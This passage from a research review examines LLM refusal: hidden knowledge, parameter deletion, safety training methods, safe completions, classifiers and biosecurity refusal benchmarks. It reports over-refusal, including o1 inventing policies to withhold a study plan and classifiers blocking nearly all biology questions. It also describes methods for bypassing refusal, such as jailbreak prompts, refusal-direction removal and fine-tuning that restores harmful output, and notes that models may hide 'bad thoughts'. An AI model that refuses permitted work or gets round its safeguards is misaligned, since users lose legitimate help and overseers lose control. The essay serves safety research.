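In Gemma 2 9B, the ranking by these scores and the ranking by the probe's predictions correlated above 0.7 for two attributes of occupations, average IQ and the percentage of women. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the model actively uses the information, but the evidence is too weak to show this. Models usually refuse such comparisons as well, so the researchers again used a prompt that gets past refusal, and a correlation between two sets of answers does not show that the activations caused either. Steering could have tested for causation, but they did not try it. They also worry that a model might give worse advice about what to study to someone whose job it associates with a low IQ, but this remains a hypothesis.

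### Was there an answer to find?

Many of these questions have no reliable answer. The study's probes learned to predict whatever number the model gave, whether or not it was correct, so a high correlation shows that the answers are predictable but not that the model contains the knowledge. A model may have no stored figure for the average IQ in Portugal and may derive one, when made to answer, from information about the country's wealth. A probe that detected wealth would then predict the answer quite well.

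Shrivastava and Holtzman tested whether the models made up their answers on the spot. They trained further probes on activations from the prompts that got past refusal. If the prompts had shaped the answers, these probes should have predicted them much better. The correlation rose by more than 0.1 on nearly every question with one prompt, while the change with the other ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. They call the improvement surprisingly small, and argue that the prompts reveal "beliefs" that the model already had. But a rise in correlation from 0.7 to 0.8 takes the explained variance from 49% to 64%, so the prompt probably shapes a fair part of the answer.

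The invented people provide another check, because there is nothing to know about them and the models must have made up every answer. The probes did much worse on them than on countries and occupations, which is some evidence that the answers about real things were not entirely made up. However, the probes also did poorly on real political leaders, even though the number of children a president has is a matter of record.

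A better test uses refused information that someone can check. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese open-weight models whose developers train them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Asked about these subjects, the models often refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods. The researchers wrote 90 questions with more than 1,500 associated facts, and mainly tested two Qwen3 models. The models sometimes answered correctly without any special effort, and they stated more of the facts after being fine-tuned on examples of honesty about unrelated topics. Fine-tuning can teach a model the knowledge it is supposed to reveal, but these examples did not contain the censored facts, so the models must already have known them.

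The researchers preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers, so their results show that suppressed knowledge can survive but not how often it does. The results may also not carry over from history to weapons, because Tiananmen Square appears in many ordinary texts, whereas a hazardous laboratory technique may appear in only a handful.

### Facts that a model recognises but never states

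Models can also fail to state facts that they have no reason to refuse. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this with a definition of knowledge based on ranking. They take every pair of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer to a question, give each answer a score, and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The score can be external, using only the model's output probabilities, or internal, using a probe on the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external one.

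One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model gave the correct answer the higher probability in three of the eight pairs, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, for a K of 1, and its top answer was "Volvo Buses", which the model had not produced once in 1,000 attempts.

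Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They then tested how well different methods ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. A probe that read the model's internal states beat the best method based on its output probabilities in every comparison, by 40% on average, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. On 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model gave that answer a probability below 1% and produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

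These are failures of recall, so they provide little evidence about refusal. But they limit what a tester can conclude after getting past a refusal, because a model that then answers wrongly may still contain the right answer. This kind of knowledge is less useful to an attacker than an answer the model can write. The probe could pick out "Volvo Buses" only because the researchers had put it on the list. An attacker would need access to the model's activations, a trained probe and a list of candidates that already included the right answer.

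### Deleting the parameters behind harmful answers

Probes show what information is present in a model, but not how the model uses it. Orgad and colleagues borrowed a method from neuroscientists, who learn what a part of the brain does by studying people with damage to that part. In Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models (14B and 32B), they looked for parameters that a model needs for writing harmful answers and for little else.

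They first collected 412 harmful requests, with answers from a version of each model whose refusal they had disabled. The loss L = −log p(answer | request) is low when the model finds an answer likely and high when it does not. For every parameter W, they computed the importance score

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as W increases. Deleting a parameter means setting it to zero, which changes it by −W and therefore changes the loss by roughly −W × ∂L/∂W, or −I(W). A parameter with a negative score helps produce the harmful answer, since deleting it would raise the loss. For example, if W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and deletion would raise the loss by about 0.1. The estimate treats each parameter separately, so it may be wrong when thousands are deleted together.

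Many of the highest-ranked parameters also help the model to write ordinary sentences. To protect these, Orgad and colleagues scored every parameter again on 412 harmless requests, this time ignoring the sign, and deleted only the set difference

S = (top fraction q for harmful answers) − (top fraction p for harmless answers)

This leaves the parameters in the first set but not in the second. The values of q and p were chosen to reduce harmful output as far as possible without much loss of accuracy on trivia questions. The deleted parameters made up between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total, or about 40,000 to 80,000 of Llama's 8 billion. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen parameters of similar size had almost no effect.

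An automatic scorer rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how willing and specific it was. Under an attack that gets past refusal, Llama's score fell from 0.55 to 0.04, but that test used the same collection of requests the researchers had used to choose the parameters. On new requests, with refusal also disabled, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after the deletion. The deletion therefore made the ability much weaker but did not remove it. When the damaged models could not refuse, they often wrote repetitive nonsense.

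Removing parameters that the researchers identified from malware answers alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The paper's earlier version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, attributed this to a unified mechanism. The revised version claims only that different types of harm share some parameters. It also notes that a model reduced to only those parameters does not work at all, so they are one necessary part of a larger process.

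### What the damaged models could still do

The next table compares Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B before and after the deletion. Orgad and colleagues bypassed the models' refusal to measure their underlying ability in every row except those for refusal and trivia.

| Ability | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing harmful answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
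| Recognising harmful requests as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Recognising harmless requests as harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Explaining why a request is harmful (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Trivia accuracy | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |

Both models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, although not quite as well as before. Llama also classified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. It refused more harmless questions in ordinary conversation too. On questions about personal finance, a subject close to fraud and insider trading, its refusal rate rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models mostly answered these questions, but often apologised first.

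Without the bypass, the damaged Llama refused every request to explain a harm, and Qwen refused 99% of them. The models' understanding of harm had survived the deletion, but anyone who saw only these refusals might have concluded that it had been destroyed.

The deletion by itself does not prove that producing harmful text and refusing it are separate abilities. Refusal might be the easier task and so survive damage that the harder one does not. Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which two patients have each lost a different one of the two abilities and kept the other. Orgad and colleagues found the same pattern in models. When they deleted parameters that support refusal, Llama's refusal rate fell from 85% to around 10%, and its harmful answers became more harmful, with scores of 0.73 to 0.78. If refusal were just the easier task, destroying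 it should have damaged harmful writing too.

The ability to refuse is also concentrated in fewer layers than the ability to write harmful content. Deleting refusal parameters in only five to seven consecutive layers removed refusal as effectively as deleting them throughout the model. For harmful writing, deletions had to cover half of Llama's layers to match the full effect, and even half was not enough in the Qwen models.

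Understanding of harm was more closely tied to refusal. Deleting more of Qwen's refusal parameters lowered the score for its explanations from 5.0 to 2.4 on the five-point scale. The resulting model would comply with harmful requests but could no longer explain sensibly why they were harmful. Asked what was harmful about a request for help in pirating and distributing software, it answered that the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates.

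### When the separation develops

Pretraining treats a malware manual like any other text, so if harmful writing has its own parameters, something must have set them apart. Orgad and colleagues repeated the deletion on OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of its training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful output they achieved at each stage without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten percentage points. A larger reduction means harmful writing is easier to separate from the model's other abilities.

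| Training stage | Reduction under an attack | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 47% | – |
| Further pretraining | 55% | – |
| Training on long texts | 78% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference optimisation | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, the deletion appears to work mainly by making the model refuse more. With refusal disabled, the deletion removed only 39% of the harmful output, compared with 94% after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The two versions wrote about equally harmful answers before the deletion (0.60 and 0.64), so a lower starting point does not explain the difference. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, the corresponding reduction was 40%.

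These results suggest that safety training rearranges how a model produces harmful text, as well as teaching it to decline. That counts against the strongest version of the common view that refusal is a thin layer over an unchanged model. The results do not show that preference optimisation causes the rearrangement. It always came after supervised fine-tuning, so additional training of another kind might have had the same effect, and Orgad and colleagues say that only a controlled experiment could tell. The rearrangement also does not remove the model's ability to write harmful text, since the OLMo model still wrote harmful answers when its refusal was disabled and its parameters were intact.

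### Did the facts survive the deletion?

Orgad and colleagues argue that they disabled the production of harmful answers but left most of the underlying knowledge intact. Part of their evidence is a control experiment in which they used the same method to delete parameters that mattered for answering 1,000 trivia questions. As trivia accuracy fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. The main deletion did no similar damage to other abilities, which suggests that it did not remove many facts.

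This evidence about hazardous knowledge is indirect, because the researchers tested general science, mathematics and trivia but not WMDP, the standard test of hazardous knowledge. Their results would not have shown a loss confined to hazardous facts. The facts most likely to have been lost are those in the harmful answers the researchers used to choose the parameters.

Their other evidence is that fine-tuning the damaged models on 30 harmful requests with answers restored much of the models' ability to write harmful answers. Thirty examples can hardly have taught a model the content of its answers to 150 new requests, which ranged from malware to violations of privacy, so most of that content must have survived the deletion.

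But the recovery was partial, and the automatic scorer overstated it. When asked for a tool that writes fake reviews of businesses, an undamaged model with the same fine-tuning described the tool's features one by one, while the damaged model gave only a name and a one-sentence description. The scorer rated these answers 0.95 and 0.81, although the second would be useless to anyone. A language model that judged how useful the answers would be to a malicious person gave the undamaged models a median score of 9 out of 10 and gave the damaged ones more low scores. Either the deletion destroyed some of the knowledge, or 30 examples were too few to repair the damage fully. More fine-tuning might show which explanation is right, but each additional harmful example makes it harder to say that the knowledge was there all along.

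### Does a refusing model compose the answer?

Even if the knowledge survives, it is unclear whether the model uses it when refusing. When the homework tutor described earlier answers "What is 17 × 24?" with its standard refusal, it may have worked out 408 internally and left it out of its reply, or it may never have done the multiplication.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two options, A and B, and told it either to answer or to withhold the answer "for safety reasons" by outputting a fixed refusal word. A linear probe identified the correct letter without error from the activations at the token where the model went on to refuse, so in this setting the model did work out the answer and withhold it.

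They also copied activations between answering and refusing runs. Copying them at a single token position from an answering run into a refusing one made the model give the answer. Copying one position from a refusing run into an answering one never produced a refusal, but copying two produced one 66% of the time and copying three 84% of the time. The first result doesn't by itself show that the refusing run already contained the answer, because the copied activations carried the answer with them. The evidence for that comes from the probe.

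This experiment differs from a real refusal of a hazardous request because Liu and colleagues told the model to withhold an answer it would otherwise have given, and that answer was a single letter the model could work out while reading the question. They also tested harmful prompts, but only selected examples, mostly requests for speeches, and they do not present the results as an estimate of how common the pattern is.

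Longer answers are different, because a model writes them one token at a time. The tenth step of a laboratory protocol normally builds on the previous nine. If the reply begins with "I'm sorry", the model never writes those nine steps, so it has no text to build the tenth on. A complete protocol seems unlikely to exist in the activations before the first word, but parts of it might, such as the name of a key ingredient or a rough outline.

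*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to look for such outlines. The method is to train probes on the activations that produce the first token of a reply, and test whether they can predict features of the whole reply, such as its length. Researchers could apply this to refusal by training a probe on requests that a model answers, with features of the finished answers as labels, and then running it on similar requests that the model refuses. If the probe still predicted what the answer would have contained, the model would be planning answers that it does not give. If the probe failed, the model might have no plan, or it might represent one differently when it is about to refuse.

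The question is easier to answer for models that write out their reasoning before replying, because they can draft the answer there in plain text. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, show that in four such models the written reasoning influences whether the model refuses, so some of the answer can appear before the refusal. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a set of safety tests for reasoning models, Qwen3-8B was asked how to get around drug detection. It set out detailed strategies in its reasoning, then refused in its final reply. A single example does not show how common this is, but *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that the reasoning is safe less often than the final answer.

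Some developers choose not to train a model's reasoning to look safe. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI made this choice for these two open-weight models because penalising "bad thoughts" could teach a model to hide them while still misbehaving. The card advises developers to filter or summarise the reasoning before showing it to users. That protects users of an app, but someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read the reasoning directly, including any dangerous information that the final reply refuses to give.

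## Can refusal be drawn out of what a model already knows, and does it improve with capability?

The text from which a model learns about poisons also contains safety warnings, trial reports and stories in which someone turns a criminal away, so the model probably also learns that people disapprove of poisoning. Some researchers therefore suspect that refusal needs little new training, because models already understand harm after pretraining and developers only have to draw that understanding out. If they are right, more capable models should also be better at refusing, because they understand harm better.

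That argument conflates understanding harm with acting on that understanding. Qwen2 answered harmful prompts even though its activations contained a usable signal that the prompts were harmful. Models could likewise get better at recognising harm as they get larger without refusing more often.

### Base models that refuse

If pretraining supplies some of what refusal needs, base models should sometimes refuse. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions, each written as a user's message followed by the start of an assistant's reply. The base models refused 48% on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, removing the refusal direction from the base model's activations almost stopped the refusals, as it does in chat models. The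 researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

Both models date from after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so their training text may contain ChatGPT's refusals. Kissane and colleagues therefore included LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data is older. It also refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and removing the refusal direction did not stop them. Steering it with its own refusal direction often made it reply that it didn't understand the request. The scoring counted any reply that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal, so it is hard to tell inability from unwillingness.

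Readers of the post doubted that the newer models were base models in the usual sense. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Qwen2, the successor to one of the models tested, had been pretrained partly on instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, refused only 13% of the harmful requests.

One reader remarked that a base model would probably predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous than an "assistant". This is probably the best reading of the result. A base model has learned which sorts of characters refuse which sorts of requests, and the label in the prompt indicates which character speaks next. Chat training has to settle which character the model plays, but it also builds many of the internal mechanisms for refusal, at least in OLMo-3, where the base model had only a weak precursor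 of the chat model's refusal direction.

### Telling a model to avoid harm

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can use its understanding of harm when told to. They studied social bias rather than weapons, using chat models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Nothing in the text indicates which, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. A model that always picked the stereotype would have a bias score of 1, and an unbiased model would score 0.

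The bias score stayed near 0 in models below 22 billion parameters and rose to about 0.20 in larger ones. Adding a sentence that asked for an unbiased answer cut the largest model's score by about 43%. Combining that sentence with a step where the model wrote out how to avoid bias before answering cut the score by about 84%. Larger models were more biased by default but also better at avoiding bias when prompted to.

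The largest model also followed the opposite instruction. It chose pronouns in almost exactly the real proportion of women in each occupation when told to match it, and mostly switched to neutral pronouns when told to avoid stereotypes. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which is better, and they warn that someone could invert their prompts to produce unethical output. With scale, the model had gained a grasp of the concept and the ability to follow instructions about it, but neither determines which instruction it gets.

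The correction could also overshoot, a mistake similar to over-refusal. With no instruction about race, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend admitting a Black student to a law class than an otherwise identical white student. With the instruction and written reasoning, it was 7 points more likely.

Later papers disputed both the size threshold and the explanation. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that smaller models also have the ability. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes from behaviour and internal activations that models are not morally sensitive and cannot make good use of outside feedback.

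### Training a model to apply written principles

An instruction works only while it is in the prompt. Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains the instruction's effect into the model. A helpful-only model first answers a harmful request. The researchers then prompt it to criticise its answer according to one of 16 written principles and rewrite the answer, repeating this up to four times. Finally, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

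In the next phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a scoring model. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to make the assistant more likely to give high-scoring replies. Bai and colleagues used about 183,000 harmful requests. People wrote the principles but did not label any answers for harmlessness.

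OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) objects that methods like this use the principles only to produce training labels, so the finished model never sees the principles and has to work them out from examples. OpenAI instead trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives this model requests with the relevant safety policy in the prompt, and records the reasoning and the answer. A grader model that can read the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples with the policy deleted from their prompts, so the model has to learn the rules to reproduce reasoning that refers to them. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, again using a grader that can read the policy.

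This method relies only partly on the model's existing understanding. A pretrained model may well recognise that a question about untraceable payments is about evading the police. But it cannot infer how much OpenAI wants it to say about car thieves' methods, so the policy has to supply that.

OpenAI (2024) reports how its early reasoning models compared with GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first.

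| Test | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to difficult harmful requests | 71.3% | 93.2% | 92% |
| Safe replies in toxic real conversations | 94.5% | 95.7% | 98% |
| Harmless requests answered, standard set | 91% | 90% | 93% |
| Harmless requests answered, set designed to look harmful | 92.4% | 94.8% | 94% |

The models got better at refusing harmful requests without refusing many more harmless ones. General capability does not explain the gain. On a set of short factual questions, o1-mini was right 7% of the time and o1 47%, yet the two refused about equally well. A model that knows much less than another can evidently refuse about as well if it has similar training and can reason before answering.

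Another of OpenAI's tests resembles the homework tutor described earlier. OpenAI used a system message to instruct the model to teach mathematics without giving away the answer, and the user tried to trick it into revealing the answer. GPT-4o withheld the answer in 33% of cases and o1 in 95%.

A model that reasons about rules can also invent them. A monitor that checked about 100,000 of o1's replies flagged 91 in which the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one example, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application because it reasoned that doing so would be cheating.

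### Where safety training does not reach

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) made the strongest early argument against relying on a model's general understanding. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may have an ability, such as reading a simple code, that none of its refusal examples exercised. If someone makes a harmful request in that code, the model can understand it but may not refuse. The paper called this mismatched generalisation and argued that scale alone would not fix it, since larger models acquire new abilities for safety training to cover. The models that refuse a request in English but answer it in a language with less training text have the same problem.

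Reasoning offers a partial remedy. In an example that OpenAI published with deliberative alignment, a user encoded a request for help hiding payments from the police. While reasoning, o1 decoded the message, recognised what the user wanted, went through the policy and refused. Once the model had put the request in plain words, its ordinary safety training applied. This is one selected example, but it shows that the ability to decode messages, which can let harmful requests get past safety training, can also help a model refuse them.

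Qi, Panda and colleagues made a different criticism in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), finding that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. Base models also became much safer when the researchers began their replies with the opening words of a refusal. This is good evidence that models learn how to continue a refusal during pretraining, and that developers need only teach them to start one. It also explains why such refusals are fragile, since a reply that starts another way may never turn into a refusal.

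Zhou, Liu and colleagues had proposed a general version of this idea in *LIMA* (2023). Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, only 13 of which involved toxic or malicious requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, which is impressive after so few such examples, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, which is too unreliable for a safeguard.

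Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx replied in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) that models keep improving at tasks such as mathematics as they are fine-tuned on more examples, which a change of style would not explain. Orgad and colleagues found that post-training reorganises how a model produces harmful text, which is also evidence against the hypothesis.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined many models' results on general benchmarks into a single capability score and checked which safety benchmark scores rose with it. Accuracy on ethics questions rose closely with capability, but resistance to attacks designed to get past refusal did not. Scores on WMDP also rose, so the more capable models had more hazardous knowledge. These are correlations across models whose developers put very different amounts of work into safety, but they are what one would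 expect if understanding comes with scale and refusal has to be trained.

### What reasoning before answering changes

Since 2025, most leading models have reasoned before they answer, but reasoning alone does not make them refuse harmful requests. According to *FalseReject* (2025), models fine-tuned only on general reasoning examples answered nearly all harmless requests that looked risky, but did very badly on safety tests. Adding examples of reasoning about such requests made them safer than comparable models that did not reason, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

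Yamaguchi and colleagues examined at what point in its reasoning a model decides whether to comply. They gave four open-weight reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, sampled five chains of reasoning for each prompt, and then sampled five replies for each chain. In all four models, replies that followed the same chain varied much less than replies that followed different chains. The variation would have been equal if the models had decided before they started to reason. For GPT-OSS-20B, the compliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of only 0.003 among replies that followed the same chain.

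The researchers then looked more closely at prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. For one request about identity theft, they compared two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning. The model refused in all 15 replies after one opening and complied in nearly all replies after the other. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a second model trained on the same teacher's outputs. Qi and colleagues had described the same weakness at the start of the answer rather than the start of the reasoning.

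In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. OpenAI had trained it with deliberative alignment, while the DeepSeek model had learned by imitating a larger model and had no documented safety training of its own. This difference in training plausibly explains the result, but the two models differ in many other ways. Removing a single refusal direction also disabled refusal less reliably in these reasoning models than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%.

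Training a model to imitate good safety reasoning does not make it consistently safe. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six smaller student models on reasoning from seven teacher models. Larger teachers did not reliably produce safer students. On many of the prompts a student failed, it replied safely in at least five of eight attempts, so it could refuse but did not always do so.

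They also compared each student's activations with those of the same model before this training. The two were more alike for unsafe replies than for safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe behaviour to what remains of the original model, but the similarity could have a simpler cause, since the training examples included many refusals and fine-tuning might change a model's activations most on the kind of text it is trained on. Whatever the cause, picking the reply with activations least similar to the original model's, out of eight, reduced successful attacks by 28–35% on average.

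Evidence about over-refusal is mixed. In a comparison reported in *STAR-S* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B refused about 13% of harmless prompts under normal conditions and 33% under ZeroThink, a method that makes a model skip its reasoning. Reasoning apparently helped the model notice when an alarming question was innocent. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) instead trains models to make the safety decision before they reason, and reports that some of them still refuse a substantial number of harmless requests.

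### Grading the answer instead of the decision

All these methods have the model either accept or decline a request, a choice that does not suit dual-use requests well. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 fully answered one request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material but refused another that asked for the same details in different words. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, but only the refused request sounded malicious.

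Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges what the model writes. The early part of the training resembles deliberative alignment, except that the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, graders then give each reply a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

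r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer to a hazardous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Multiplying the scores gives a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a general explanation 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to write the general explanation. However, multiplying the scores does not set a hard limit on dangerous detail. An answer that goes slightly too far, scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, would earn 0.72, more than any of the others. The method therefore depends on graders who severely mark down even small amounts of dangerous detail.

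Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise identical models, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice 2.

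The biology results are more informative. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. The researchers also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, although these models differ in much more than their safety training. Graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 42.7% of o3's unsafe biology answers and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

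Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automatic graders. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the other model's reply more helpful in 30%.

Safe completion requires more understanding than refusal does. A model can refuse a question about a pathogen because it recognises the subject, but to give only the harmless part of an answer, it must be able to tell roughly which details would help an attacker.

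### Refusal in the models of late 2026

Current models rarely fail on plainly harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, gave harmless replies to 99.78% of them in the company's tests. But more capable models do not always do better, even within one company. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.05% for the earlier and smaller Sonnet 4.5, and it refused more of them when it reasoned first. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but describes Claude Mythos 5.1's results as mixed compared with those of its predecessor, Mythos 5.

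According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's latest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. It is also far more capable of attacking computer networks. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get past its cybersecurity safeguards, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI credits new training methods for this gain. In OpenAI's broader tests of this kind, other AI models wrote the attacks, and half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so the improvement extends to some unfamiliar attacks. The results give no evidence that greater capability alone produced the improvement.

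A 91.5% refusal rate is also less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If the model had an independent 91.5% chance of refusing each attempt, it would have only about a 17% chance (0.915²⁰) of refusing all of 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and these prompts were unusually difficult, but the calculation shows why companies do not rely on the model's refusals alone.

Anthropic's most capable public model, Fable, also depends heavily on separate classifiers, which can block a request that the model itself might have answered. Another model may then answer instead. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

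At first, those classifiers blocked far too much. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw Claude Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a test of long tasks for AI agents, it refused about 35%, and some science questions went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Blocking a whole field makes little use of what the model understands about an individual request.

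Some classifiers use what the model already knows by reading its activations, on the same principle as the Latent Guard filter described earlier. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind to GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a deployed system in which classifiers that need little computation screen every conversation and pass suspicious ones to classifiers that need more. The system combines linear probes with classifiers that read the text. The probes add little computation because the model has already produced the activations. The system reduced computation by a factor of 40 compared with a single large classifier and blocked only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

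These classifiers come closest to drawing out a judgement the model already has, because they can act on a sign of harm even when the model's own refusal fails. They still need training examples that show which activations should count as dangerous. They also protect only models that a company runs on its own servers, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers.

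## Does a model refuse more precisely when it knows what it is refusing?

Hazardous and harmless biology share a vocabulary and often the same causes, so a model that learns only to refuse hazardous questions tends to refuse harmless ones too. Some researchers think teaching the model more about what it must refuse would fix this, although the usual instinct is to keep such material away from it.

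Current systems refuse imprecisely. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task asks an AI agent to design peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. One hazardous task asks for advice on producing the protein in an attached file, and only the file reveals that the protein is a toxin. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' separate filters. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%.

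Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusal follows the wording of a request rather than the biology. They note that systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. But the same correlation would appear if some companies were stricter about everything, so the higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence.

Precision also depends on where the line should be, and researchers disagree about that. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models sets of three protein-design requests that differed mainly in how dangerous the target protein was. They scored the models with Youden's J, which subtracts the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections, so a model that refuses everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by how often it refused. However, they classify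 a request for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin as dual-use, while Wintermute and colleagues classify the very similar cobra toxin request as routine.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, propose three tiers rather than a single division between what models answer and what they refuse. Models would refuse a narrow set of catastrophic topics for general users, discuss dual-use methods only with verified researchers, and answer everything else. The last tier includes harmless questions about alarming subjects, which over-cautious systems wrongly refuse. According to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused some standard medical exam questions on anatomy and physiology, although outside testers can't tell whether the model or a classifier was responsible.

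### Marking hazardous sentences

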